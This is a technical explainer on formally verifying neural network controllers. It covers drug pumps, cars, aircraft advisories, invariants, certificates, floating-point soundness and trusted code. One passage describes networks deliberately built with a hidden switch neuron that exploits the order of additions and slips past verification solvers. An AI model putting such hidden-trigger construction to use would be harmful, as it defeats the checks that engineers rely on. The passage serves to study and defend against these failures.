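C(D, t) = D × kₐ / (V × (kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the blood volume. This rises to a single peak at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. The total concentration is the sum over all the doses so far.

The proof assumes that the interval between doses is at least as long as the time to the peak. When the pump gives a new dose, the drug from every earlier dose is then already declining. The total can therefore never exceed the concentration at that moment plus the peak of the new dose. This leads to ψ:

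current concentration + peak of the network's dose ≤ limit.

Induction on the number of doses completes the argument.

In the exported file, kₐ is 4.5, kₑ is 3.5, V is 10, the limit is 30 and the interval is 2. The peak comes at time ln(9/7), or about 0.251, and each unit of the dose adds about 0.0415 to the peak concentration. At a concentration of 10, ψ allows a dose of up to about 480.

Marabou could not check this formula directly. Its linear constraints have no logarithms or exponentials, and the peak time ln(9/7) is irrational, so no fraction or finite decimal equals it. The specification therefore uses decimal bounds. At the peak, e^(−kₑt) is between 0.4149 and 0.4150, and e^(−kₐt) is between 0.3227 and 0.3228. Marabou uses the largest difference these bounds allow, 0.0923, while the exact difference is about 0.0922, so ψ is very slightly stricter than necessary. Rocq's interval tactic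 then proves that the exact exponentials lie within the bounds. Rocq also has to prove that the interval between doses is long enough, because this condition contains the peak time too.

The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long and uses existing libraries for derivatives, limits and exponentials. Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first proof in a general-purpose prover that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe for unlimited time.

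In the published version, the exported properties do not quite imply the theorem. At a concentration of exactly 30, ψ permits only a dose of 0. Daggitt and colleagues adapted the specification because Marabou has difficulty with strict inequalities, and the exported properties require a dose above 0 and, close to the limit, below 0.001. Such a dose could raise the concentration from 30 to 30.00004, which has no medical importance. The model's total also omits any drug already in the blood at the start, though the same argument would cover that drug if its concentration is declining. The theorem only rules out overdoses, so a pump that gave far too little would also satisfy it.

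### Motion between control steps

For the pump, people had to work out ψ themselves. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for physical systems, can produce ψ from an existing safety proof. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) shows how to use the ψ it produces for neural networks.

In differential dynamic logic, the logic of KeYmaera X, formulas can contain small programs. A program can assign a value to a variable, choose a value freely, test a condition, follow a differential equation for some time, or repeat a part any number of times. The formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of the program α.

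Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the method with a toy car. Its position p must stay above 0, and its controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. The program repeats two lines:

choose any v for which p + T × v > 0
let p change at the rate v for at most T seconds.

The invariant is p > 0. During one round, the car moves in a straight line from p towards p + T × v. Both positions are positive, so every position between them is too.

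The first line is a control envelope, which describes every choice that is safe. If T is 0.5 and the car is at p = 1, the envelope allows any velocity above −2. Once the user has proved the envelope safe, a method called ModelPlex converts it into a condition on the controller's inputs and outputs. For the toy car, this gives the following ψ:

if p > 0, then p + T × N(p) > 0.

Teuber and colleagues proved that a network with this property inherits the envelope's safety for unlimited time.

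The logic can therefore cover every moment between two control steps, which the crosswind model leaves out. The controller can act at irregular intervals, as long as it never waits longer than T. Quantities such as T can remain symbols, so one proof holds for all their values. Engineers can also reuse envelopes that others have already verified.

### Conditions with squares

For more realistic vehicles, ψ usually contains squares. A car that approaches another at relative speed v and can brake at rate B needs a distance of v²/(2B) to avoid hitting it. At 10 metres per second and B = 5 metres per second squared, this is 10 metres. The invariant for Teuber and colleagues' cruise control is that the gap is positive and at least v²/(2B). Marabou and similar solvers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues built a tool called NCubeV.

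NCubeV encloses each curved condition between straight pieces and passes the resulting linear problems to nnenum, an existing neural network solver. If nnenum finds possible violations, it returns regions of inputs, and within each region the network reduces to a single linear formula. NCubeV substitutes this formula into the original curved condition and uses Z3, a general-purpose arithmetic solver, to check whether the region contains an actual violation. This check involves the network's few inputs but none of its neurons. For ReLU networks and polynomial conditions, the method is sound and complete.

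Checking cruise-control networks took 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the network's size and the choice of straight pieces. The main test was a version of the system that advises pilots to climb or descend. It uses a separate network for each possible previous piece of advice, and each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons. Teuber and colleagues took the control envelope from earlier work on aircraft.

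| Previous advice | Result | Hours | Regions with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 feet per minute | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 feet per minute | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Four stronger orders to climb or descend | unsafe | 3.66 to 4.89 | 5,259 to 11,323 |

For the unsafe networks, most of the running time went into listing every violation. Finding the first one took between two minutes and an hour and a half. In one example, the pilot has followed advice to climb when the network's advice suddenly changes to a descent, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later.

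The two proofs assume that the other aircraft flies level and leave out the advice "clear of conflict". When the other aircraft was climbing or descending, a partial search found violations in these two networks as well. The proof for "do not climb" also needed the exact check with Z3, because the straight pieces alone gave false alarms.

### Invariants without a theorem prover

In the methods so far, people found ψ or proved the envelope it came from. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) automates the search for ψ, which it calls a bridge. The user supplies a candidate invariant. A neural solver bounds the network's outputs over the whole candidate, and Z3 checks whether every output within these bounds leads back into the candidate. If the check is inconclusive, the algorithm splits the candidate into smaller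 boxes and tries each one.

For the water tank, with levels from 0 to 1 as the candidate, the algorithm would cut at 0.5 and then at 0.75. These three pieces are enough, whereas the earlier proof used four equal cells. The resulting ψ is a list of output bounds, one for each piece.

The list has to link outputs to inputs. Zhou and Tripakis show this with a counter that must stay between 0 and 3. Its controller returns 1 at 3, which resets the counter, and −1 at other values, which adds 1. If ψ only required the output to be 1 or −1, it would also allow −1 at 3, and the counter would reach 4.

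They tested the algorithm on controllers that move an object through a rectangular region, with two hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 neurons each. The algorithm finished every check in under six seconds. When Z3 was given the network and the plant together, it took 40 to 52 seconds for the smallest networks and more than an hour for all those with over 56 neurons per layer. The algorithm proved that the candidate is inductive for 17 of the 18 controllers. For the other, it proved that the candidate is not inductive, because some step leads out of it. That step may start from a state the system never reaches, so the controller may still be safe.

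The plant had only two state variables and linear motion in discrete steps. With more state variables, the number of boxes can grow as quickly as it did for finite abstractions, and the algorithm may go on cutting forever. The user also still has to find the candidate.

### Learned certificates

Another automatic approach is to search for a certificate, a function of the system's state whose existence proves the claim. A barrier function is a certificate for safety. It is at most 0 in every starting state and above 0 in every unsafe state, and no step takes it from at most 0 to above 0. The states where it is at most 0 therefore form an inductive invariant.

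A Lyapunov function certifies that a system settles at a target state. It is smallest at that state and decreases along every run that hasn't reached it. For the water tank, the distance |x − 0.75| is such a function. Each step multiplies this distance by 0.6 if the level is above 0.5, and reduces it by 0.1 at lower levels. The level therefore approaches 0.75 from any starting point, which an invariant alone would not prove.

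For complicated systems, a suitable function may not be known. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes how to train a second neural network as the certificate. The training uses sampled states, and a solver then checks whether the network meets the conditions in all states. Some methods train the controller at the same time. For systems with random disturbances, the certificate can be a supermartingale, a function whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. It can bound the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe.

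A learned certificate is a proof once a solver has checked it. For that check, the solver has to reason about the certificate and the plant together, and often about the controller too. Daggitt and colleagues object that a learned certificate is itself an unverified network, but this is true only if the check is skipped, which according to Teuber and colleagues happened in some projects. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues wrote that verified certificates for neural controllers in continuous time covered only linear controllers with a single layer. They found no comparable work on unlimited time with more than 30 neurons, whereas their own aircraft networks had 270.

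### When there is no usable ψ

If a system has an inductive invariant, some ψ exists, because ψ could require f to agree with N on every input. That ψ would be useless, since the second half of the proof would then contain the whole network. A useful ψ has to be much simpler than the network and still strong enough to guarantee safety. For a network that steers from camera images, there may be no such property, because it would have to describe in terms of pixels which images show a car near the edge of the road.

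The solver also has to support ψ. Daggitt and colleagues did not use Vehicle on the verification competition's benchmarks because these need nonlinear conditions. Vehicle can express such conditions, but NCubeV can't yet read Vehicle's query format.

A network may also violate ψ without being dangerous. Suppose the crosswind car's network returns exactly s − 2s′ when both readings are within 2 of the centre, and something arbitrary otherwise. It can violate ψ at a reading of 3. But as long as the readings stay within 2, the bracket in the formula for p″ is 0, so the position stays within 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. The readings therefore stay within 2, and the car never reaches the inputs where ψ fails. A different ψ, which covers only readings up to 2 but requires the output to be exactly s − 2s′ there, would be enough to prove this network safe.

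### When the network violates ψ

Prebet and colleagues had a good invariant ψ, but neither of the two networks they trained satisfied it. Each network controls a car that follows another on a single-lane motorway, and it reacts at least once every T seconds. The car ahead can brake or accelerate at any time. The invariant is that if the car ahead braked as hard as possible and the car behind braked only at its guaranteed minimum, they would stop more than a car's length apart. Suppose both drive at 30 metres per second, and the car ahead brakes at 10 metres per second squared and the car behind at 5. Their stopping distances are 45 and 90 metres, so the gap must exceed 45 metres plus a car's length.

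KeYmaera X ran all the proofs about this model in about three minutes. NCubeV then checked the first network in 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions that violate ψ. Simulations that started from one point in each region produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead braked hard. Braking could have avoided all 538 crashes in ordinary traffic. During training, the cars ahead had rarely braked hard, so the network had not learned to allow for it.

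For the second network, Prebet and colleagues made emergency braking common in training and started most runs from states in which a crash was still avoidable. They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons to speed up verification. The new network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with hard braking, but NCubeV found 11,059 regions with violations. Simulations started in these regions led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with hard braking.

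In 221 of these cases, the simulated car would have crashed even if it had braked immediately, which the proof rules out. The simulator's coarse time steps caused this discrepancy. With finer steps, the crashes under immediate braking disappeared, but almost all of the crashes caused by the network remained.

Engineers can use the violations to retrain the network again, or they can check ψ while the car is driving. For the runtime check, a monitor tests each action before the car carries it out and substitutes braking if the action is unsafe. A variant called a shield substitutes the network's next most likely safe action instead. In 1,000 runs with hard braking, the first network crashed 996 times on its own and never with either the monitor or the shield. Checking at runtime requires no proof about the network, but a safe action must always be available.

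## What must still be trusted after a proof or a passed check?

The proof that the crosswind car never leaves the road is about a function on the real numbers and four equations for wind and motion. An actual car would run a compiled program that rounds its numbers, and the wind would not follow the equations exactly, so the car could leave the road even if the proof is correct. Bugs in the verification software can also make a false claim look proved.

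### Addition depends on the order

The 32-bit floating-point format includes every whole number up to 16,777,216, which is 2²⁴. Just above that, it includes only the even ones, so a computer rounds 16,777,216 + 1 back to 16,777,216. Suppose it adds four numbers from left to right:

1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 = 2.

Every intermediate result here is exact. If the computer starts with the large number, it loses both 1s:

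16,777,216 + 1 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0.

The 64-bit format handles these numbers correctly but has the same problem at 2⁵³.

A neuron computes a sum of this kind, and the order of its terms can vary. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that machine-learning software splits sums across processor cores, picks different algorithms depending on the load, and merges layers to save time. ONNX, the file format that most neural solvers read, doesn't specify an order. The same network file can therefore produce slightly different outputs on two machines, or on one machine at different times.

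Careful solvers allow for rounding in their own calculations by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the exact real-valued result always lies between them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call this theoretical soundness and show that it doesn't guarantee practical soundness, where the deployed network's output also lies within the bounds. For example, a solver that adds the four numbers above from left to right never has to round, so both its bounds are exactly 2, but a device that starts with the large number returns 0.

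Szász and colleagues took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a neuron whose weights form a sum like the one above. The neuron acts as a hidden switch. Depending on the result of the sum, the network either works normally and classifies 98.11% of the test images correctly, or changes its answers and gets only 0.11% right. When they ran one such network on a graphics processor with PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, it got 0.11% right with images supplied one at a time and 98.11% with images supplied in groups of ten.

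They then tested eight solvers in ten configurations. All ten detected the switch in the easiest network, and all ten missed it in two others. One misbehaves only at a numerical precision that the solver doesn't use. The other adds 512 ones, a large number, and its negative, and misbehaves only if the large number is added near the beginning. Szász and colleagues found no such order in the eight environments they tried, but they argue that a solver should still cover it, because the full set of possible orders is very hard to determine.

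Someone has to build such a network on purpose. Ordinary controllers have much smaller weights and deviate much less. For example, Attala's three versions of the Segway network differed by at most 10⁻⁶. Classical error analysis also provides a bound that holds for every order. If a computer makes k additions in 32-bit arithmetic and nothing overflows, the error is at most about

k × 2⁻²⁴ × (sum of the absolute values of the terms).

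For the four numbers above, this is about 6, which is large enough to allow for a result of 0 instead of 2. For a neuron that adds 100 terms whose absolute values total 50, it is about 0.0003.

Later layers can magnify these errors, so an engineer has to work out how much they can change the output. The network's property can then include a margin for that change. Suppose rounding changes the output of the crosswind controller by at most 0.001. If Marabou proves the property ψ with a limit of 1.249, the deployed controller satisfies it with the original limit of 1.25. The theorem about the car also needs a small change. It covers every function f, but a network whose output depends on the order of addition is not strictly a function of the readings. The theorem can instead allow any output within the limit at each step, and the proof still works because it uses only that limit.

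Exactly covering every possible order of additions is probably impractical. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the smallest or largest result is NP-hard. If the device always uses the same order, a solver can follow it with the same precision and rounding. Quantised networks avoid the problem because the order doesn't change a sum of whole numbers as long as nothing overflows. Work on floating-point networks continues, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

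### Errors inside the solver

Solvers usually calculate in floating point, so they can also be wrong about the real-valued network. Julian and Kochenderfer found that Reluplex reported actions for cells where those actions don't occur. Those errors were harmless because they only added possible behaviours, but an error that hid a real behaviour could let an unsafe system pass the check.

In 2021, Zombori and colleagues designed a network to cause such errors. In later tests by Szász and colleagues, the solvers MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly missed the network's hidden behaviour. Szász and colleagues attribute this to the solvers' use of numerical optimisation, which can itself introduce rounding errors. Solvers that rely on passing bounds through the layers detected the behaviour.

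Engineers can easily expose a false counterexample by running the network on the input that the solver returns. Cordeiro and colleagues mention competition benchmarks that produced false counterexamples because the violation existed over the real numbers but not in floating point. A false "no violation" is harder to catch because the solver returns no input to test. Engineers can compare the answers of several solvers, which helps if only one of them has a bug. It would not have helped with the two networks that got past all ten configurations, because every solver had the same weakness.

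### Certificates for "no violation"

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, extended Marabou to justify such answers with a certificate that a simpler program can check. An example from earlier shows what a certificate contains. The network

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

never returns more than 1 for x from 0 to 2. Suppose the question is whether y can be 1.1 or more. Let a be the output of the first neuron and b the output of the second. Since x is never negative, a equals x. This gives two equations:

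x − a = 0
a − b − y = 0.

The certificate splits on the phase of the second neuron. If the neuron is inactive, x is at most 1 and b is 0. Adding the two equations gives x − b − y = 0. But y is at least 1.1, so the left side is at most 1 − 0 − 1.1 = −0.1 and cannot be 0.

If the neuron is active, there is a third equation, x − 1 − b = 0. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives 1 − y = 0. The left side is again at most −0.1, so this case is impossible too.

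The certificate consists of the split and the multipliers for each case, which are 1 and 1 for the inactive case and 1, 1 and −1 for the active case. Farkas's lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear equations and bounds has no solution. For a larger network, the splits form a tree, and every branch ends in a list of multipliers. Marabou may need a long search to find this tree, but a checker only has to confirm that the splits cover all cases, then multiply, add and compare.

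Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and uses floating point, so rounding errors could affect it too. In 2025, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues presented a checker that uses exact arithmetic (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*). Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so they could prove theorems about the same program they run. They proved that if the checker accepts a certificate, the original set of equations, bounds and ReLU conditions has no solution.

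Exact arithmetic takes longer. On two sets of benchmarks, Imandra took on average 4.56 to 4.76 times as long as Marabou's solving and checking together. That is acceptable for a check that engineers run once per trained network.

Size is another obstacle. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues write in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* that such proofs "tend to be extremely large". Marabou uses two equations per ReLU neuron, so a network with 300 ReLU neurons needs about 600 multipliers for each case. If the search ends with 10,000 cases, the certificate can contain six million multipliers.

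Some software must still be trusted after the checker accepts a certificate. Another program translates the network file into equations and calculates the starting bounds for the inner neurons, and the checker's theorem assumes both are correct. The equations also use real arithmetic, so the certificate does not cover rounding on the device.

The York group does not yet check certificates in Isabelle, though Attala and colleagues suggest reconstructing them there with the help of two general-purpose solvers, CVC4 and CVC5. The Segway network's tolerance of 0.085 therefore still depends on Marabou's result being correct.

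Vehicle has the same limitation. It stores Marabou's results with a hash of the network file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Daggitt and colleagues use the hash to make a proof in Agda fail if someone retrains the network without verifying it again. The export to Rocq has the same protection, but the exports to Isabelle and Imandra do not, so proofs there would still pass after the network had changed. The hash shows only that Marabou examined this particular file, so it cannot reveal an error in Marabou's search.

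### Axioms and locales

The crosswind property ψ is an axiom in Rocq and Imandra, where every later theorem can use it, but a locale assumption in Isabelle, where it is available only inside that locale. This difference matters if a property contradicts itself.

Suppose a property requires a positive output for readings up to 2 and a negative output for readings from 2 upwards. No network can satisfy it at exactly 2, where the output would have to be both positive and negative. A network whose output is positive below 2, zero at 2 and negative above 2 violates the property only at that point, and a solver that uses floating point could miss the violation. Rocq would then have an axiom that implies both f(2) > 0 and f(2) < 0. Because any statement follows from a contradiction, Rocq would accept proofs of false statements, such as 0 = 1 or a claim that an unsafe car stays on the road.

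In Isabelle, the contradiction cannot spread beyond the locale. Outside it, the theorem reads "if a controller satisfies this property, the car stays on the road". This is still true but useless, because no controller satisfies the property. Anyone who wants to apply the theorem to a particular function must first prove that the function satisfies the property, and will discover the problem then. Daggitt and colleagues chose a locale to avoid adding unproved axioms that apply everywhere.

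Users can also check that a property doesn't contradict itself by finding a simple function that satisfies it. For the crosswind car, the formula s − 2s′ satisfies ψ because the expression that ψ bounds is then exactly 0. Rocq users can do the same, and Rocq can list all the axioms a theorem depends on. The two approaches are about equally safe for careful users, but a careless mistake does less damage with the locale.

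A property can also be free of contradictions but false for the trained network. Stating it as an axiom or in a locale doesn't prevent this. The theorem about the car is still true, but it doesn't apply to this network.

### Several copies of one requirement

Without a tool like Vehicle, engineers typically write the network's requirement three times, as a training penalty, a solver query and a statement in the prover. They have to judge for themselves whether the three mean the same thing. If the training penalty is wrong, the network will probably fail verification and need retraining, but if the query differs from the statement in the prover, the proof can be false.

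Query formats make it easy to misstate the property being checked. Suppose a network's output must lie between 1 and 2. In VNN-LIB, the standard format, users can only check whether a condition is possible, so they have to describe a violation, which here is an output below 1 or above 2. If they write "and" instead of "or", the query describes a number that is both below 1 and above 2. The solver correctly reports that this is impossible, even if the network violates the requirement, and Imandra would accept the certificate.

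The printed Rocq file for the crosswind car is missing brackets, so its axiom covers network inputs from −2.75 to 3.75. Marabou checked only inputs from about 0.09 to 0.91.

Vehicle reduces this risk by generating all three versions from one specification. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that its training penalties and solver queries match the specification, but they did not formalise the export to theorem provers. In their 2026 paper, they prove by hand that one step of the export preserves the meaning of logical expressions, provided that Vehicle's type checker is correct. They acknowledge that a prover's users must also trust Vehicle's code, but consider a mismatch unlikely because Vehicle's language is much simpler than a prover's logic.

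The file formats are also imprecise. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that neither VNN-LIB nor ONNX has a formally defined meaning. The ONNX documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence with no mathematical definition. Two programs could therefore interpret the same file differently without either breaking the standard. A working group has begun preparing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

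### The world outside the model

The proof that the water tank never overflows assumes that the inflow raises the level by 0.1 per step. If the inflow actually raises it by 0.25, a full tank overflows at the next step, because a fully open drain lowers the level by only 0.2. The model checker's result and a proof in Isabelle would both still be correct, because both are about a tank with an inflow of 0.1. Neither method can find this error, so someone has to measure the flow in the actual pipe.

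Proving the claim for a range of inflows makes the measurement easier to use. If the inflow is c instead of 0.1, a full tank moves to a level of 1 + c − 0.2, so c must not exceed 0.2. That bound is also enough for every other level. A theorem prover can prove the result with c as a symbol, and a symbolic model checker can let c vary from 0 to 0.2. Engineers then know how large an inflow the controller can handle and can install an alarm for anything above it.

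Sensors are often harder to describe than pipes. Daggitt and colleagues call their crosswind car "a toy scenario" and note that real driving involves much more complicated motion. Their model allows any sensor error up to 0.25, but a camera's errors depend on light, weather and image processing, so a single number can't describe them. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which the accuracy of image recognition varied by 6% when the study included camera noise and image-processing software. A proof that starts from the processed image doesn't account for any of these effects.

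The requirement can also be incomplete. The antibiotic pump's requirement, for example, sets no minimum dose. A prover or model checker cannot detect a missing requirement, so doctors and engineers have to notice it when they read the specification. This is a good reason to write the specification in ordinary units such as metres or milligrams.

### How much code has to be right?

Theorem prover kernels range from a few hundred to a few tens of thousands of lines of code. Bugs outside the kernel can make a proof fail but cannot create a false theorem. Reachability tools and neural solvers usually have no such kernel. CORA's verdict comes directly from its set calculations, so an error in one of many routines could hide a collision. CORA also relies on MATLAB, a large commercial program. Desmartin and colleagues consider it nearly infeasible to verify a mature neural solver such as Marabou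 directly.

| Result | Software that must be correct |
|---|---|
| CORA verifies a closed loop | CORA and MATLAB |
| Marabou finds no violation | Marabou |
| Imandra accepts Marabou's certificate | Imandra and the program that writes the equations |
| Isabelle proves a theorem on its own | Isabelle's kernel |
| Isabelle uses a Marabou result through Vehicle | Isabelle's kernel, Vehicle and Marabou |

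All five results also depend on compilers, operating systems and processors.

When Isabelle relies on Marabou without a certificate, it loses much of the advantage of its small kernel. The kernel checks that ψ keeps the car on the road but cannot check that the network satisfies ψ. If Marabou misses a violation, the kernel will correctly derive a conclusion from a false assumption, and the car may leave the road.

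The kernel is still useful here because it checks the argument about wind, motion and unlimited time, so users have to trust Marabou only about one pass through the network. With CORA, unverified code does everything, including the repeated calculations in which small errors can accumulate. If Isabelle could check Marabou's certificates, users would no longer have to trust Marabou's search, but they would still have to trust the software that translates the network and its specification into equations.
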